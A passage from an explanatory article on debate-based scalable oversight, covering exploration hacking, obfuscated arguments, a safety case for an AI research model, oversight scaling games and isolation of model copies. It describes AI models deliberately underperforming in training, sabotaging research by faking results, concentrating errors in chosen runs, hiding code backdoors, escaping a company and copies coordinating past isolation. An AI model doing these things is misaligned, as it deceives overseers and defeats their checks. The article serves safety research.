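Buhl and colleagues therefore call for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that a model isn't missing out on large rewards. They think this is easier to define than the absence of scheming. Their suggestions include freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably already playing close to her best. This test is weaker if Bob is a copy of the same model, because he may be deliberately underperforming too. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. They say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee and expect it to require new ways of examining a model's internal workings.

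A protocol that is sound against every prover limits the damage from exploration hacking. In debate with a sensitivity limit, if a program plays Bob and the judge is reliable, an Alice that has avoided learning the honest strategy is as likely to be caught in a false answer as any other dishonest Alice. Exploration hacking would then deprive developers of useful answers but wouldn't get false ones accepted. This protection covers only answers that go through a debate, not those the trained model gives later without one.

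### What if the model's reasoning has no human-sized steps?

Every design that relies on human judgement needs claims that people can judge, but a model may reach its conclusions through patterns it learned from more text than anybody could read. To study this problem, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving added a second oracle to the theory in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. The first oracle represents human judgement, and the second represents the debaters' learned intuition. Either can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The second can answer every question the first can, and some others.

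Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that it should be possible to break all of a model's reasoning into human-sized steps. They reason that human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and that computer scientists generally expect any reasonable kind of computer to be able to simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But the human-sized version may be much too long to use. If its length grows as the cube of the original's length, 1,000 steps of machine reasoning become a billion steps for people.

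Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing out the long version. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that rely on machine intuition, and each of them expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge:

1. Alice writes out the 1,000 machine steps.
2. Bob picks one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 human-sized ones.
4. Bob picks one of those, and a person judges it.

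Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With five levels of this kind, she would write 5,000 instead of 10¹⁵.

This saving depends on Bob knowing which step to pick. Alice may confidently answer 1,000 questions to which the second oracle's true response is "I don't know". If one of her answers is false, neither debater can tell which, and Bob must have all 1,000 steps expanded to be sure of finding it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, stated in terms of what the debaters know.

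Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. In the earlier example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime because no interval contains a factor, although she can't search the intervals. Bob could multiply two large primes and question a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product, which he already knows. If the copy can't answer, Bob can move the debate to his own question and win there. If it can, he has to go back to attacking a step in Alice's argument.

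This works only if Bob can make questions with hidden solutions and Alice can't distinguish them from real ones. Neither is always possible. Suppose the task is to find an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to all zeros. Bob can't prepare a solved example, because finding one is as hard for him as it is for Alice. If the question can instead ask for an input that gives any chosen output, he can pick an input, hash it and use the result as the target. A reader also objected that an honest Alice might know the factors of the original number but not those of Bob's. The reply was that the two questions would have to be provably similar in difficulty, and that nobody knew how to define this usefully.

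Prover-estimator debate, a later design, still requires Alice to know whether each of her subclaims is true. Buhl and colleagues note that some truths may be knowable only through experience with many examples. Their example is "research taste", a sense of which projects are worth pursuing that researchers often can't defend by argument. A protocol that rejects such knowledge is less useful but still safe. They worry more about false claims with convincing arguments, such as arguments in which a debater changes the meaning of a word between subclaims. Cross-examination between copies can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

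We don't know how often either problem would arise in practice. Irving has written that most experiments since the original 2020 work were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. The absence of such arguments from recent results is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

### From correct answers to safe conduct

A model that answers almost every question correctly could still do harm through its few wrong answers, or behave differently once it is in use. Buhl and colleagues describe what a developer would need to show in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it, and they focus on the danger of sabotage, such as faking experimental results.

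The company would use two copies of the model. One would advise researchers but couldn't run code. The other would work in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers would send it a question and let it work for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It would send back something like a research paper, and the developers would reset the data centre. They wouldn't ask it questions that involve value judgements.

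The safety case rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that feasible strategies exist, signs that training has levelled off, and an exploration guarantee | Nobody knows how to get the exploration guarantee |
| A model that plays this well is wrong on only a small share of questions | A proof that debate finds what a complete examination would find, and trials of human judges | Little is known about people's systematic errors or the stability of real research questions |
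| The error rate stays low while the model is in use | Continued training | Developers would have to show that they retrain often enough |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Somebody has to do this analysis for a real system |

The second claim is difficult because developers have no known correct answers to check the model's answers against. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process that would follow up every possible argument and counterargument and have a person judge each one, which would take too much work to do in practice. The developer would argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process gives true ones. The theorem on prover-estimator debate now supports the first half of this argument, if the model's arguments are stable and the model understands them.

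The second half depends on the people judging. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Irving points out that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Debate will reproduce that optimism if the judges share it.

For the third claim, the developer keeps training the model for as long as it is in use. All of the model's answers and actions go through debate, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results with the same reward as before. A model that behaved well in training only to gain more freedom later would therefore still be in training. Finished papers get a more thorough check. The developer trains a version of the model to assess each paper, holds several debates about it, and uses the paper only if it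 passes every one.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total harm would then be at most proportional to

hk√T + heT,

where h is the most harm one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and e is the error rate that remains after debate training. If the model makes four times as many decisions, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. Continued training therefore gradually deals with errors caused by new circumstances, but errors that debate can't detect keep adding up at the same rate.

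The fourth claim is that sabotage takes more bad actions than the model can get away with in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, or ten bad actions on average. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors are independent, it would succeed in about one run in four million. But a model could save its errors for the runs where they matter. If it took 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, the average would still be ten, so a developer would need a limit on the errors in each run.

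None of this works when a single action could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could instead hold debates on actions before the model takes them, though they are far from confident that this would be enough. They hope that early systems in low-stakes settings could help with the research needed for more dangerous ones. They judge the whole argument "not strong with current techniques".

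These designs also leave open the question of how much honest answers lead to good conduct. A research paper can mislead its readers even if every statement in it is true, and a debate about whether it contains false claims may not reveal this.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this whole line of work from the perspective of safety engineering. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases are mostly written to justify a system that already exists. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies how to train the model, where to run it and how to keep correcting it. But its starting point is a training method and the question of what that method could justify, while an engineer would normally start with the hazards.

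### How large a gap can an overseer bridge?

The safety case assumes a model only slightly better than people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured what happens as the gap widens. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

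1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings in the game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues described the link between general ability and skill at a game with a three-part line. Skill is flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slope of the middle part shows how much skill a model gains as its general ability increases.

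| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | Who gains more from greater ability? | Oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | Work out who the hidden player is | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue before the judge | Judge which side is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a malicious flaw in a program | Spot it | Houdini | 10.0% |
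| Wargame | Escape from a fictional AI company | Stop the escape | Guard | 9.4% |

The last column gives results for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on until the steps cover the whole gap of 400 points in general ability. Using more steps makes each one easier, but it also adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

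Nesting can improve the overseer's chance of success, but only in a game that already favours the overseer. Suppose each player's skill at the game rises point for point with its general ability. If the game favours neither side, a Guard 400 points behind in general ability has a 9% chance of success in one step and 6% in two. If the rules give the same Guard a 400-point advantage, its chance is 50% in one step, 58% in two and 56% in three.

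These success rates are low for a safety measure. Engels and colleagues compare the task with aviation, where US rules require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. Even the debate result is not encouraging, because a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

However, the games had none of the structure that gives debate protocols their guarantees. The debates were free-form, and the researchers assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The figures, which come from models available by early 2025, are best read as estimates of how oversight performs without a protocol that has proven guarantees. Repeating such a protocol could raise the success rate, but not where the overseer makes the same mistake every time.

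More recent work suggests a single rating for general ability may be the wrong measure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the critic's advantage over the judge in recognising correct solutions predicted whether debate would help, while the judge's own ability to solve the problems didn't. A wide gap between critic and judge can therefore help, as long as the judge can still check what the critic points out.

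Irving says that the theory of prover-estimator debate assumes that the two debaters, Alice and Bob, have similar computing power and the same learned intuition, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Debate could in principle let a person judge a far more capable model, but only if the opposing debater is equally capable, so a trusted older model can't safely take Bob's place.

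Kenton and colleagues mention another limit of current experiments. Their judge and debaters were all Gemini models with similar designs and training data, and people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways from that judge. They add that companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, and their experiment would match that setup fairly closely.

### Can developers really keep copies apart?

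Several designs need copies of a model that can't communicate or remember. These include cross-examination, proofs with several cooperating provers, and rewinding. The safety case also relies on resetting the data centre between runs.

Developers can't assume that isolation works as intended, so they have to test it, preferably with a model that is trying to break it, and monitor it while the protocol runs.

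Leaking even one bit of information to the prover could undermine the rewindable proof of Guan and colleagues. The prover's record has to pass two kinds of check, one for whether it leads to the claimed output and one for whether its oracle answers are true. If the prover could tell which kind was under way, it might keep two records and answer from whichever would pass.

Copies of a model can also coordinate without exchanging messages, because their shared training may lead them to make the same choices in the same situation. This doesn't break cross-examination or rewinding, which both allow the prover to plan its answers in advance and only require that it can't adapt them to the other questions. It is a more serious problem for the safety case, because resetting the data centre won't stop errors from adding up across runs if every run independently continues the same sabotage.

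Developers who can't ensure isolation can choose a design that doesn't need it. One option uses cryptography: the prover commits to a hashed list of answers, which it can't change later regardless of what it remembers. Another uses a formal specification, so that a fixed program can check a formal proof regardless of how many models worked on it. Neither option is available for work that only people can judge and that nobody can write out as a procedure in advance.

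### Who uses these designs?

By late 2026, the strongest evidence of a major AI company working on debate training came from Google DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and plan further work, including on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. They present this as an experiment and don't say that the company trains its released models this way. Debate also took more training steps to reach peak accuracy than training with a judge alone, partly because they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and because only half of each batch improved Alice's solutions.

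Simpler, related methods are more widely used. Developers routinely train models on mathematics and code with rewards from programs that check the model's output, and DeepSeek trained its mathematical model with critics that assess proofs and further critics that assess those critics. Neither method has two provers compete under rules backed by a soundness theorem.

The UK AI Security Institute has been one of the main supporters of the theory. It says one of its alignment team's research agendas is based on the gaps in the debate safety case. Its funding programme, the Alignment Project, lists complexity theory, game theory and guarantees for reinforcement learning among its research areas. Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the sketch came out, has since announced a new research organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, and a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.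 He describes its work as a portfolio of approaches to the safety of superintelligent AI, so interactive proofs will probably receive only part of the money.

Neither the DeepMind experiment nor the safety case sketch identifies a frontier model trained with one of these protocols. A company could be using one secretly, since AI companies don't disclose many of their training details. According to Buhl and colleagues, several companies had committed by 2025 to producing safety cases or similar documents for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. If a company relied on debate, such a document would be the natural place to explain how it had dealt with exploration hacking and errors by human judges.
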